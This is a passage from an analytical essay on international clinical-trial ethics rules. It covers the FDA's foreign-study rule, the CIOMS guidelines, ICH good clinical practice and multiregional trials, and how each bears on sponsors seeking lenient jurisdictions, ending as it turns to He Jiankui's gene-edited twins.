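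According to the FDA's summary of the comments, supporters of the change liked having the same standard for foreign and domestic studies. Opponents feared for participants in poor countries and thought that other governments would copy the United States. Several suggested requiring both the Declaration and GCP. The FDA replied that GCP already protected participants, and that even studies inside the United States did not have to follow the Declaration. It also noted that the EU's 2001 directive on clinical trials mentions the Declaration without making it part of the binding articles. This comparison was selective, because an article of the EU's 2005 directive named the 1996 version.

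The fullest case against the FDA's break with the Declaration came from Lurie and Wolfe, the critics of the zidovudine trials. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* accused the agency of pursuing a long-held goal of weakening the Declaration, chiefly to protect placebo trials. The Declaration came from 82 national medical associations, while the ICH guideline came from that body's six founding parties, with almost no say for consumers or poor countries. The guideline also left out conflicts of interest and the duty to publish results. The letter argued that outside changes to the Declaration were no reason to abandon it, because the FDA had already shown in 2001 that it could keep using the 1989 text.

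Public Citizen was largely right on that last point. The regulation included the applicable text, so a sponsor who read it could hardly be very confused. The FDA's better argument was that a fixed text goes out of date. But that was a reason to update the reference or add GCP to it, and the agency rejected both options because it did not accept what the newer Declaration contained. The disagreement over placebos seems to have mattered more than the talk of confusion suggests.

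### What changed for a sponsor

Complying with the rule would cost a typical company little. The FDA interviewed seven firms that had submitted studies of the kind the rule covers, and all seven said they already followed good clinical practice (GCP). The agency's highest estimate of the extra paperwork was 32 hours per study. At $30 an hour and about 575 studies a year, the whole industry would spend $552,000 a year. Seven firms' accounts of their own conduct are weak evidence, but the rule would still cost little if the FDA's estimate were several times too low.

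The placebo restriction that the FDA dropped in 2008 had probably mattered less in practice than on paper. The 1989 text assured every patient in a control group of the best proven treatment, with no exception. Read literally, it was at least as strict as the 2000 text to which the FDA objected. But the FDA told Skierka and Michels that the Declaration had been "reasonably ok" on placebos until 2000, so it had evidently not read the 1989 wording as a ban and does not seem to have enforced it as one.

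The new rule is stricter in some respects. Besides meeting the conditions on consent, incentives and inspection described earlier, a sponsor must now explain how it monitored the study and trained the investigators. This raises p in the decision rule, provided that inspectors actually visit the study sites.

In other respects the rule is looser. It no longer mentions stricter host-country law and leaves host countries to enforce their own rules. Public Citizen feared that companies would break those rules in less important markets to win American approval. The rule also leaves room for sponsors to choose a lenient ethics committee. They no longer have to send the FDA the names and qualifications of the committee's members, only keep them on file. The host country need not have approved the committee, and the FDA refused to require proof that its members had any training.

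The split gave sponsors at most a little more freedom to run placebo trials abroad. The FDA's rule on foreign studies does not stop a sponsor from giving a placebo where a proven treatment exists, but the host country's regulator and ethics committee must still agree. Neither the FDA nor Public Citizen identified a company that had moved a trial because of the difference. The old rule would not have applied to the zidovudine trials either, unless somebody had submitted their results in support of a drug application, and their funders were looking for a treatment that poor countries could afford.

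### A fixed version or the latest one

If the American regulation had automatically followed every revision of the Declaration, the FDA would have had to reject foreign placebo studies as support for a new drug from October 2000 whenever a proven treatment existed, while still accepting US studies with the same design. From October 2002 it could have accepted the foreign studies again if there were methodological reasons for using a placebo, and from October 2008 only if patients also faced no risk of serious harm. A company that began a long trial in 1999 might have enrolled patients under one rule and submitted the results under another. A clause tying each trial to the version in force when it started would have solved that problem, but not the conflict with American law.

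Citing a fixed version of the Declaration avoids these surprises and protects participants if a later revision is weaker, but it also excludes later improvements. In March 2013, FDA's *Acceptance of Foreign Clinical Studies*, an information sheet for ethics committees and investigators, still referred sponsors of foreign medical device studies to the 1983 version or to local law, whichever protected participants better. FDA was therefore applying different ethical standards to foreign studies of drugs and devices.

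Updating a regulation that cites a fixed version of the Declaration is slow. The FDA took almost four years to turn its 2004 proposal into a final rule. The World Medical Association revised the Declaration or added notes to it in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2008, so an agency working at that speed would nearly always have been at least one version behind.

The FDA also refused to incorporate the ICH guideline, even though it had a seat at the ICH and had helped write the guideline. One reason was that this text, too, could change outside the FDA's control. A study that follows the guideline meets the FDA's own definition of GCP, but a study that follows a comparable standard from another country may meet it too. This arrangement lets regulators cooperate while keeping control of their own law, but it also means that no outside body can raise the American standard.

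The fear that other governments would copy the United States has not obviously come true. Skierka and Michels began surveying regulators four years after the new US rule took effect. Nearly all the regulators still called the Declaration relevant, and most said they followed the latest version. Following it was easier than it would have been in 2000, because the 2008 clause let each regulator decide what counted as serious harm or a compelling reason. The American regulator also thought the 2008 version had "largely repaired" the problem with placebos. The World Medical Association adopted that version in October 2008, the month the FDA's rule took effect.

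## The CIOMS guidelines

The Declaration of Helsinki deals with placebos in a single paragraph, while the CIOMS guidelines have five pages on the choice of control group. Part of that discussion covers what sponsors owe patients in a country that cannot afford the best treatment, a question the zidovudine trials left open.

### Who writes them, and why

CIOMS is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that still works closely with WHO. Its 45 members include national academies of sciences and medical research councils, according to *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (2016), an article in the medical journal JAMA. Experts from drug companies sit on most of its working groups, but CIOMS excludes them from some, such as those on medical ethics (CIOMS, 2026). Companies therefore had no part in writing these guidelines, although they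 helped write the ICH's standard.

CIOMS and WHO began the work in the late 1970s because general principles were not enough for countries with few resources. The Declaration's instruction to send protocols to an independent committee was little help to doctors in countries without one. *Working groups*, a history on CIOMS's website, explains why CIOMS later revised the guidelines three times. The first version, from 1982, predated the HIV pandemic. When researchers proposed large HIV trials, CIOMS issued a second version in 1993. It had no specific provisions for the later dispute over foreign-sponsored trials in poor countries, so CIOMS commissioned eight papers on the subject and published a third version in 2002. The fourth, from 2016, also covers research on health data and incorporates separate guidelines on epidemiology.

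A chair and ten members took about four years to write CIOMS's current guidelines, the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), with advisers from WHO, UNESCO and the World Medical Association. Where the members could not agree, they kept the 2002 wording. WHO's committee on guidelines approved the process but exempted the final text from its review, on the grounds that the text dealt with values and moral principles. WHO's research ethics committee read the whole draft and commented at length. CIOMS lets a study continue under the version of the guidelines originally applied by the ethics committee that reviewed it.

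As of June 2026, CIOMS did not seem to be working on a fifth version. Its *Newsletter # 54* (2026) reports on working groups about drug safety and related subjects, none of which is revising the ethics guidelines. A joint statement in the same issue still cites the 2016 text. A revision would make sense, though, since the Declaration has changed since 2016. The World Medical Association (2024) put the alignment of the CIOMS guidelines on the agenda of a meeting about revising the Declaration.

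### How rule and commentary work together

The 2016 text has 25 guidelines. Each opens with a short rule, followed by a longer commentary that defines the terms, gives examples and sets out exceptions. CIOMS uses "must" for requirements that carry more moral weight than those it states with "should".

Guideline 5, on control groups, shows why a committee needs both the rule and its commentary. Under the rule, the control group should normally receive an "established effective intervention". If one exists, researchers may withhold it and give a placebo only if they have compelling scientific reasons and doing so results in no more than "a minor increase above minimal risk". Without the commentary, a committee would have to guess what most of these terms mean.

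The commentary counts the need for assay sensitivity as a compelling scientific reason, and several regulators also cited this need to Skierka and Michels. Minimal risk is what an average, healthy person faces in daily life or at a routine medical examination. A trial that withholds a hair-loss treatment for a few months would meet this standard. A minor increase is only a fraction above minimal risk, and a reasonable person must find it acceptable.

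The benchmark of an average, healthy person gives sponsors less reason to forum shop. CIOMS explicitly rules out judging a trial against the daily risks of people in the host district. If committees used that standard, they could approve the riskiest trials in the poorest and most dangerous places, where people drive on dangerous roads and have little medical care, and sponsors would have a reason to look for such places.

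### What the host population should get

A study must first have social value, which means that its results must matter for people's health. CIOMS gives the example of a "seeding trial", which a company presents as research but runs to get the participating doctors used to prescribing its drug. Such a trial has no social value, however carefully the company treats the patients. The 2024 Declaration's drafters rejected the phrase "social value" as too vague, but CIOMS makes it the main justification for research on human beings and spends two pages explaining it.

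In poor settings, the research must also respond to the health needs or priorities of the people where it takes place. This addresses forum shopping more directly than the rules on consent or risk do, because a committee can ask why the sponsor chose that place. A study does not meet the requirement if the knowledge would mainly benefit other populations. CIOMS allows an exception for solidarity. For example, during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, researchers tested vaccines for safety in poor communities that had no Ebola.

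A determined sponsor could probably get around the requirement. According to the commentary, researchers can meet it by showing that a study will produce new knowledge about treating a condition present in the community. Because diabetes is present almost everywhere, a company testing an expensive diabetes drug for the American market could claim to be responding to local needs in nearly any country. The committee would have to judge who the results were really for, and the company would have no reason to be frank about that.

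The rules on access after the trial make it more expensive for sponsors to make such a claim. Sponsors and researchers must make every effort to provide a successful product to the host population as soon as possible, and CIOMS expects them to negotiate prices, royalties and distribution with local authorities and communities. They must also plan for participants to have continued access to a treatment that has shown significant benefit. This duty is stronger if stopping the treatment would leave someone unable to communicate or live independently, and weaker if the treatment only relieves a minor complaint.

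These duties are limited. Participants' access may end when the public health system supplies the treatment, or after a period that the sponsor, researchers and community agreed on before the trial. CIOMS sets no minimum period, and a poor community that badly wants the trial is in a weak position to insist on ten years of access instead of one.

### Who pays for local review

All these rules need a local committee that can apply them. The contents list of CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research Involving Human Subjects* (2002) already includes a guideline on strengthening review. Under the 2016 text, sponsors and researchers who go to a place with no ethics committee, or an untrained one, should help to establish or train one before the study starts. Their contribution depends on the size of the project. A short study of medical records requires little, but the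 sponsor of a vaccine trial lasting several years should contribute a good deal.

If sponsors did this, a company that went abroad to escape scrutiny would have to pay to improve scrutiny there, which would raise C and lower S in the decision rule. But the guideline only says sponsors "should" do this, as far as is reasonably possible. Companies that were not forum shopping are probably the most likely to comply.

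Sponsor money also creates a conflict of interest. CIOMS forbids researchers and sponsors to pay a committee directly for capacity-building or to tie the money to a decision on a particular study. They must provide funds specifically for ethics training and review. These rules prevent the most obvious form of bribery, but they do less to protect the independence of a committee whose members know that the hospital's new laboratory depends on the next trial. CIOMS acknowledges this problem when it warns that community leaders may want sponsored research to make up for inadequate funding.

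### When the two committees disagree

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch company wants to test a cheap new vaccine against a diarrhoeal disease that kills young children. A good vaccine exists, but the host country's health ministry cannot afford it. The company plans to give half the children the new vaccine and the other half a placebo. A Dutch committee approves the plan, but the host country's committee objects that the control group should get the existing vaccine.

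Guideline 23 requires ethical review in both the sponsor's country and the host country for any "externally sponsored" study, which includes research that an outside organisation finances. A company could not avoid this requirement by arguing, as it might under the Declaration, that hiring a contractor is not collaboration. The ethical standards should also be no less stringent than those for a trial in the Netherlands.

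The Dutch committee would struggle to justify its approval. The existing vaccine's price is not among the compelling scientific reasons in Guideline 5. The risk of death from diarrhoea is also more than a minor increase above minimal risk, though the company could reduce it by treating sick children quickly. The case for a placebo would be much stronger if the local strain of the virus were so different that nobody knew whether the existing vaccine worked against it. CIOMS describes placebos as usually uncontroversial in that situation.

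So far the host committee seems to be right. But another passage in the commentary deals with almost exactly this case, in which a country cannot provide an effective treatment for economic or logistic reasons. CIOMS reports considerable controversy and gives two arguments against placebos: a sponsor that can supply a treatment for a serious disease seems obliged to do so, and it may be better to negotiate lower prices than to develop an inferior product. Yet CIOMS doesn't forbid the trial, and instead tells the host committee to seek expert opinion on whether a placebo trial would serve the country's needs, and to check the plans for care and for using the results afterwards.

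The company could read this passage as permission subject to two checks. The host committee could quote the same guideline and reply that the rule itself contains no exception for poverty.

The host committee can still stop the trial in its own country, despite the Dutch approval. Researchers need approval before they begin, and CIOMS insists that local committees be "fully empowered to disapprove" a study they consider unethical. CIOMS is less explicit about the sponsor's committee, but a refusal there should presumably also stop the trial, since the review would otherwise be pointless.

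The company can appeal. CIOMS wants committees to have a clear procedure for appeals, but Guideline 23 does not specify who should hear them. The company can also redesign the trial, but this is harder if it runs in several countries, because the method has to be identical at every centre. A local committee may adapt the consent form to local culture, but it cannot simply give its own patients a different control treatment. It has to submit the change to the sponsor or the lead institution for consideration. The company would then have to change the trial in every country or drop the country where the committee objected.

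The company can instead take the same protocol to a neighbouring country. Guideline 23 encourages committees in different countries to communicate, but it does not oblige a sponsor to tell the next committee about an earlier refusal. This is the most serious gap on forum shopping, because the company could approach one host country after another with the same Dutch approval until a committee agreed. If a community is severely split over a study, CIOMS even recommends that the committee urge the researchers to go to another community.

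### Evidence of uptake

The guidelines have attracted plenty of interest. In 2014, more than 800 people attended the session where the working group discussed its draft with ethics committees from Asia and the Western Pacific. Later, 57 institutions sent over 250 pages of comments. CIOMS reported in 2026 that other authors still cited its work on research ethics more than any of its other work. *Newsletter 48* (CIOMS, 2024) describes the CIOMS secretary-general presenting the 2016 text to an international conference of drug regulators in India.

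These attendance and citation figures show that people read and discuss the guidelines, but not that anyone obeys them. According to CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research involving Human Subjects* (2002), the text was meant to help poorer countries define national policies. A proper test would be to count the countries that have copied the guidelines into their own rules, ask their ethics committees whether they have ever used them to refuse a foreign trial, and find out how many committees have the training and money that Guideline 23 calls for.

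The Declaration itself may offer better evidence of CIOMS's influence. CIOMS required review in both the sponsoring and host countries in 2016, and the World Medical Association added its own rule requiring approval in both countries in 2024. CIOMS's vice-president, Dominique Sprumont, writes in the CIOMS newsletter that the association's former secretary-general helped bring CIOMS's views into the 2024 revision. He does not mention this rule, so the connection is only plausible. If it is real, some of CIOMS's influence came through changes to a better-known text.

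### Too many texts?

CIOMS issued the joint statement of 2026 with a network of European ethics committees and an association of European doctors. The statement appeals to the Declaration, the CIOMS guidelines and the ICH's standard. The number of such texts keeps growing. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, which CIOMS lists among the works that cite it, describes a proliferation of guidelines during the COVID-19 pandemic. IFAPP (2025), a federation of associations of doctors in drug development, reports another statement on global norms for research ethics.

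A sponsor can exploit the differences between such texts. The Declaration compares new treatments with the "best proven" one, whereas CIOMS also accepts a treatment that is not the best if the profession considers it a reasonable option. A company that wants to test its drug against an older, weaker competitor would therefore be better off citing CIOMS. The Declaration is more permissive about placebos, which it allows if there is a good methodological reason and patients face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. A trial that left people in considerable pain for several weeks might meet that condition, but it would hardly fall within the CIOMS limit of a minor increase above minimal risk.

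The two organisations have tried to prevent this. According to CIOMS's *Composition of the Working Group*, an adviser from the World Medical Association joined the drafting partly to avoid inconsistencies. The association also has a seat on CIOMS's executive committee. Hans van Delden, who chaired the working group, thinks the 2016 and 2024 revisions brought the texts much closer together, and he is probably right. But the texts still differ on placebos, which caused the most trouble.

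The counterargument is that CIOMS's detail helps a weak committee refuse a study. A small hospital's committee facing a foreign company's lawyers and statisticians can point to a sentence that forbids it to use local poverty as the benchmark for risk, so it doesn't have to invent the argument. The Declaration is too short to help much in this way.

I find that reply persuasive where CIOMS takes a clear position, as it does on the benchmark for risk and the local committee's right to refuse. It is much weaker on placebos in poor countries, where both sides can quote the commentary and the company probably has more people to search it. Overlap does the least harm when a committee knows the texts well enough to insist on the stricter one. In the surveys from Cameroon and Nigeria, most trainees barely knew the Declaration, so I doubt that many people in host countries have read a CIOMS document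 of more than a hundred pages.

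## The International Council for Harmonisation

Drug companies have a stronger reason to follow the guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) than CIOMS's. A company that ignores ICH's standard for clinical trials may spend years on a study that no major regulator will accept as evidence for the drug. If it follows the standard, it can submit largely the same evidence to regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan and a growing number of other countries.

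### One body of evidence for many markets

ICH members agree on what a company has to show about a medicine and how to show it, and each regulator then decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. Without this agreement, one regulator might require a six-month toxicity study in rats and another a twelve-month study, and a company that wanted to sell in both markets would have to run the longer study or run both.

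ICH had published nearly 70 guidelines by 2021, according to its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). One of them, from 2000, gives companies a common format for the application they send to regulators. In November 2025, ICH adopted a common template for trial protocols, according to *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols* (Eglovitch, 2025).

This mutual acceptance is looser than the OECD's binding system for chemicals. No ICH regulator has to accept a foreign trial, and two regulators can reach opposite decisions from the same results. But a company has a good chance that neither will reject its trial because of how it was run.

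The arrangement also discourages forum shopping by raising L, the loss in the decision rule. In the earlier example with p at 0.1, the sponsor saved $10 million by moving and faced an expected cost of only $7 million. If a second regulator with an equally valuable market applies the same standard and would refuse the same data, L doubles from $40 million to $80 million and the expected cost rises to $11 million (3 + 0.1 × 80). The sponsor then stays, even though nobody inspects more often. This works only if the second regulator learns of the problem and also refuses the data. Otherwise, the sponsor can still sell there.

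### Who belongs and who votes

When the six founding parties launched ICH in April 1990, WHO, Canada and a few others joined as observers. ICH remained an informal conference for 25 years and became a non-profit association under Swiss law on 23 October 2015. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), a set of slides by the European Commission official who chaired the new association's Assembly, lists the aims of the change. ICH wanted to involve more regulators, separate their decisions more clearly from industry's, be more open, and depend less on industry's money.

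To join, a regulator must already have implemented three guidelines: Q1 on testing how long a medicine keeps, Q7 on making active ingredients, and E6 on good clinical practice (GCP). It must also have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years and supplied experts to working groups. The E6 condition helps against forum shopping, because a country has to adopt the trial standard before it can vote on changing it.

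ICH grew from 8 members and 2 observers in 2015 to 18 members and 33 observers by June 2021. Egypt's regulator was the first from Africa to join, according to Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*. Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025, when SBE News (2025) put the total at 25 members and 41 observers. Pakistan and New Zealand became observers in June 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2026).

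At the next assembly, in Prague, ICH admitted Hong Kong as its 20th regulatory member on 17 November 2026 (*HK joins int'l drug standards body*, 2026). With the six industry associations, that should make 26 members. Oman became an observer the same month, according to Oman Observer's *Oman joins ICH as 'observer'* (2026).

Membership in ICH shows that a regulator has adopted certain standards, but not that it can judge a new medicine by itself. Hong Kong's government had expected to need eight to ten years to move from observer to member, and it took three. But when ICH admitted it, the government had not yet opened the centre that is meant to give the city its own capacity to evaluate and approve drugs. Membership also does not affect rules outside ICH's guidelines. E6 does not make countries' privacy laws the same, for example, and trials moved to Hong Kong, among other places, after Europe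 and California tightened theirs.

The Assembly of all members decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise each member has one vote, but only regulators may vote on adopting a guideline. Hong Kong's regulator therefore formally has the same voting power as the FDA. In the World Medical Association, by contrast, the associations that pay dues for many doctors have the most votes.

The founders have more influence over what reaches the Assembly. A Management Committee recommends new topics and advises whether to adopt, amend or withdraw a guideline. Under the rules that Lindström-Gommers described in 2016, eight members have permanent seats: the three founding regulators, the three founding industry associations, and the regulators of Canada and Switzerland. The Assembly can elect up to six more members, at most two of them from industry, so industry can hold up to five of the 14 seats.

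### How E6 was written and revised

According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug and medical device regulation, a new ICH topic may need a concept paper or a business plan before the formal five-step procedure begins.

1. Experts from regulators and industry write a technical document, and the leading experts on the topic sign it.
2. All members, including industry, should agree on the document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
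3. Regulators collect comments in their own countries, and the working group revises the text.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each country puts the guideline into practice under its own law.

According to ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, people from countries outside ICH can comment at Step 3 too, usually through an industry association. At Step 5 in the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency turns the text into a European guideline.

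E6 has been through this procedure several times, most recently for its third revision, R3. ICH split R3 into a main text, which contains general principles and an annex on ordinary trials, and a second annex on newer kinds of trial.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1996 | First version of E6 |
| 2016 | Second revision, with more on risk-based monitoring and electronic records |
| 2018 | ICH paper on "GCP renovation" |
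| June 2020 | European workshop with patients, consumers and health professionals |
| May 2023 | Draft of R3's main text |
| November 2024 | Draft of Annex 2 |
| January 2025 | Final version of R3's main text |
| July 2025 | Main text takes effect in the EU |
| 3 June 2026 | Final version of Annex 2 |
| 15 January 2027 | Annex 2 takes effect in the EU |

The main text took six to seven years from the 2018 paper to the final version. Annex 2 was faster but still took 19 months from draft to final text, and Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, found no major changes between the two. ICH's revised guideline on stability testing also took 19 months, from a draft in April 2025 to the final version on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). The shelf life of medicines rarely divides countries,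 so much of the time probably goes into consultation and coordination rather than resolving deep disagreements.

The speed matters less for drug trials, which often last several years, than it would for AI models that developers replace within months. It still causes some trouble for drug trials because each country sets its own starting date, so the sponsor of a trial in ten countries may have to work under two versions of E6 at once.

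### What E6 demands, and how inspectors can check it

E6 divides responsibility for a trial among the ethics committee, the investigator and the sponsor. The committee reviews the protocol, the consent form and the investigator's qualifications before anyone enrols, and it continues to review the trial afterwards. The 1996 text recommended at least five members, including one who was not a scientist and one with no ties to the institution running the trial.

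The investigator is the doctor or other researcher responsible for the trial at one hospital or clinic. Investigators must obtain each participant's consent, follow the approved protocol and promptly report serious harm to the sponsor. They may depart from the protocol without prior approval only to protect a participant from immediate danger. They must also account for the trial drug and keep the original medical records that support the data they send to the sponsor.

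The sponsor is responsible for most of the rest. It designs the trial, chooses the investigators, supplies the drug and watches for safety problems across all the sites. It may pay a contractor to do any of this, but it remains responsible for the result.

Sponsors must also monitor the trial. Traditionally, a monitor travelled to each hospital and compared the reported data with the patients' records. Since 2016, E6 has put more emphasis on checking the data for suspicious patterns from a central office and visiting the sites where mistakes would do the most harm. For example, a statistician might notice that one clinic has reported almost identical blood pressures for forty patients, and the sponsor can then send someone to find out why.

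The monitor works for the sponsor, so regulators need a way to check the trial independently. E6 therefore requires records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened. Suppose a company reports that patient 112 had a blood pressure of 148 on 3 March. An inspector can ask the clinic for the original reading, compare its date with the date on the consent form, see whether the pharmacy had handed out the drug by then, and check whether anyone later changed the figure in the database. These checks make fabrication much harder, because a false reading has to be consistent with all the other records.

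This is an advantage over the Declaration, which has few provisions that an inspector could check against a file, but it helps only where inspectors visit.

Annex 2 makes checking harder in some ways. It covers trials in which people take part from home, trials built into ordinary medical care, and data from sources such as existing health records. Eglovitch reports that the final version lets researchers obtain consent through a video call and requires sponsors to make sure any data from ordinary care are fit for purpose. A participant in a remote village no longer has to travel to a hospital. But if a wearable device sends readings straight to a server, the clinic may have no paper record for the inspector to compare them with, and the check then depends on the device and the software.

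### When a regulator accepts foreign results

A trial may follow E6 perfectly and still provide little evidence about a regulator's own population. The Japanese regulator, for example, might suspect that a dose suitable for Americans is too high for Japanese patients, who are lighter on average. ICH's 1998 guideline E5 explains when such concerns justify asking for more data. It separates differences in patients' bodies, such as genes and weight, from differences in their surroundings, such as diet and medical practice.

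E5's main tool is the bridging study, a smaller study in the new region that tests whether the foreign results apply there. If Japanese patients respond to the same doses in much the same way, the regulator can rely on the large foreign trial instead of asking the company to repeat it. The regulator is more likely to need a bridging study when a slightly higher dose is toxic, or when the body breaks the drug down with an enzyme that varies between populations. It may not need one for a drug without such complications.

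Under E5, a company usually finishes its trials in one place and then asks whether another regulator will accept them. E17, which ICH adopted in 2017, is about planning one trial for several regulators from the start. Suppose a company wants to sell a new blood-pressure drug in the United States, the EU and Japan. It expects the drug to lower blood pressure by 4 points more than a placebo, and patients' results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. (These numbers are invented.) For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of patients in each group is

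n = 7.84 × 2 × 10² / 4² = 98

So one trial needs 196 patients. If each of the three regulators wanted a full trial in its own population, the company would need 588, and half of them would get a placebo. The 392 people in the second and third trials would have taken part in research that added little to what the first trial showed.

The drawback of the single trial is that few of its patients come from any one country. If 28 of the 196 are Japanese, 14 in each group, the estimate of the drug's effect in Japan has a standard error of 10 × √(2/14), or about 3.8 points. Even if the drug works equally well everywhere, the Japanese patients on the drug have roughly a one-in-seven chance of doing worse on average than those on the placebo. A regulator that insisted on a statistically convincing result in its own country would again have to ask for a full trial there.

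E17 addresses this by having the company decide in advance how many patients each region will contribute and how it will judge whether the results are consistent. Regulators look at the overall effect and then check whether any region differs enough to cause concern. The company can also combine regions if the patients and their medical care are similar. With 42 East Asian patients per group instead of 14 Japanese patients, the chance of a misleading reversal drops to about 3%. The company should discuss these choices with regulators before the trial starts, because afterwards it would be tempted to pick whichever grouping made the drug look best.

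A single trial also needs a comparison treatment that all the regulators can accept. In 2022 the FDA turned down sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial took place only in China, and asked for a new trial in several countries. The company had compared the drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although many American patients were by then getting a newer kind of treatment. The FDA's refusal shows that mutual acceptance has limits even between ICH members, and that a regulator can discourage trials in a single convenient country without accusing anyone of misconduct or of seeking out lax rules.

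### Did it shorten Japan's delays?

Japan is the obvious place to look for an effect. Its regulator had long wanted data from Japanese patients, and companies often finished their work in America or Europe before starting in Japan. In 2007 the Japanese government estimated the resulting delay behind the United States at about two and a half years. It attributed a year and a half to later development and a year to slower review, and set out to eliminate both within five years. That year, the health ministry also issued guidance encouraging companies to include Japanese patients in global trials.

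The delay later shrank considerably, but ICH doesn't account for all of the reduction. Common trial standards can shorten development, since companies no longer have to wait and start again, but they don't speed up regulatory review. The government also planned to hire 236 more reviewers at about the same time. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2007 is therefore weak evidence for the effect of common standards.

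A better comparison would be between drugs approved in the same years, some tested in global trials that included Japan and others in separate Japanese studies. Companies probably choose global trials for the drugs they most want to sell quickly, so part of any difference would still come from the choice of drug. Avoided trials are even harder to measure, because no registry lists the trials that companies didn't need to run.

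More recently, some drugs have not reached Japan at all. In 2023 the health ministry counted 143 drugs that American or European regulators had approved in recent years and Japan had not. For 86 of them, companies had not begun development in Japan. ICH makes it cheaper to enter another market, but a small American firm may still see little point in paying for a Japanese application if it expects low prices there. The market incentive that makes companies follow E6 is therefore weakest in countries where they expect to earn little.

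### Industry's seat and the founding club

The most common objection to ICH is that drug companies help to write the rules that regulators then apply to them. ICH was also secretive for many years. RAPS once complained that it released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings. But in 2012 ICH gave regulators the final say on guidelines, and from 2013 it published meeting agendas, reports and the work plans of its expert groups. RAPS's *ICH to minimize role of industry in harmonization* reports another change that let the American, European and Japanese regulators agree to start work on a topic even if industry opposed it.

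These changes address only part of the objection. Industry's experts still help to draft the technical document, and all members should agree on it before the regulators adopt a draft. Industry cannot take part in the final vote, but most of the text already exists by then. Companies know things that regulators need to know, such as which records are useless and what a requirement will cost, but patients and the people of host countries also have useful knowledge, and they have no comparable seat. The European workshop of June 2020 let patients and consumers give their views on E6 early, which is better than consulting them at the end but much less than a seat in the drafting group.

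Industry's presence raises more concern about the strictness of the standard than about forum shopping. Large companies that sell everywhere may push for a lower common standard, but they have little reason to push for one lenient country. They want the same rules everywhere, and once they have paid for the staff and systems that E6 requires, they don't want to compete with rivals who haven't.

ICH's second weakness is that it began as a group of three rich regions. New members from Africa, Asia and Latin America have made it more representative, and each has the same vote as a founder. Yet the founders keep their permanent seats on the Management Committee. Members also owe a fee and pay for their own travel, which is a minor expense for the FDA but may be a serious one for a regulator with a few dozen staff. Observers do not have to implement the guidelines, but they have no vote. Some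 regulators outside ICH borrow from its guidelines, as ISPE points out, so they may apply standards they had no part in writing.

Critics are also right that E6 contains little ethical guidance. A company could document every dose and signature in a trial that should never have taken place. E6 leaves many of the hardest questions to the ethics committee, and it has nothing like the CIOMS duty to make a successful drug available to the people of the host country.

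The gap is narrower than it was when Public Citizen criticized E6 for leaving out the duty to publish results. R3's principles now include registering trials in a public database and posting their results. ICH's guideline on control groups, E10, generally advises against a placebo where an existing treatment would prevent death or irreversible harm. ICH could also reply that it never meant to replace the Declaration, whose principles E6 invokes. That is reasonable if regulators apply both texts, but the FDA's rule on foreign drug studies now requires only GCP.

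### Uneven implementation and the WHO draft

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, says the success of ICH's guidelines depends heavily on whether regulators implement them in their own countries. ICH commissioned surveys on this in 2019 and 2024. For the 2024 survey, researchers asked both regulators and companies how well each regulator followed the guidelines, and their answers largely agreed. According to the European Medicines Agency, the survey found that the EU implemented the guidelines adequately and made no unjustified changes.

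Surveying companies is a good way to find regulators that demand studies ICH's guidelines do not call for, because the companies have to pay for those studies and will certainly notice. But companies have no such reason to complain about a regulator that adopts E6 word for word and then seldom inspects anyone. Lax enforcement matters more for forum shopping, and a survey of opinions could easily miss it.

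WHO has had its own GCP guidelines since 1995, a year before ICH finished E6, and it published a new draft in 2026. A WHO text appeals to countries outside ICH because nearly every government belongs to WHO and drug companies have no vote there. But it lacks the market incentive. WHO does not license drugs for sale in any country, so national regulators, funders or ethics committees would have to require compliance with its guideline.

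The new guideline's usefulness will depend partly on how closely it matches E6. If the same consent forms, safety reports and patient records satisfy both, a hospital in a country outside ICH could follow WHO's version and still produce results that the FDA or the European regulator would accept. If the two guidelines differ, the hospital would need two sets of procedures, and a sponsor would have one more text to choose from.

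## Human genome editing and the WHO registry

He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the twins' embryos, was not seeking approval for a medicine, so the market incentive behind ICH's standard did not apply to him. He worked in Shenzhen and announced the birth of the girls, Lulu and Nana, on 26 November 2018. He used CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut.

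### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui aimed to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018) reports that he admitted within days, at a summit in Hong Kong, that this had failed in Lulu. The edit may well have disabled the gene in Nana, but it also gave her a protein that nobody had studied. Lu Falong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared her to a mouse in a test of two new mutations.

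The experiment broke rules that already existed. The Declaration of Helsinki required researchers to get a committee's approval and to register the study before recruiting participants. China's trial registry also required registration before recruitment, and the health ministry had issued guidelines on assisted reproduction and on ethics. Elsewhere, according to AFP's *WHO launches genetic research register after designer-baby scandal* (2019), about 30 countries had laws that directly or indirectly barred all clinical use of germline editing (editing embryos, eggs or sperm).

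China's weakness was enforcement. Caixin Global could not establish the penalty for breaking the registry's rules or the ministry's guidelines. The Economist's *The affair of the gene-edited babies rumbles on* attributed the country's reputation as biotechnology's Wild West to loopholes, a lack of penalties and health workers' ignorance of the rules.

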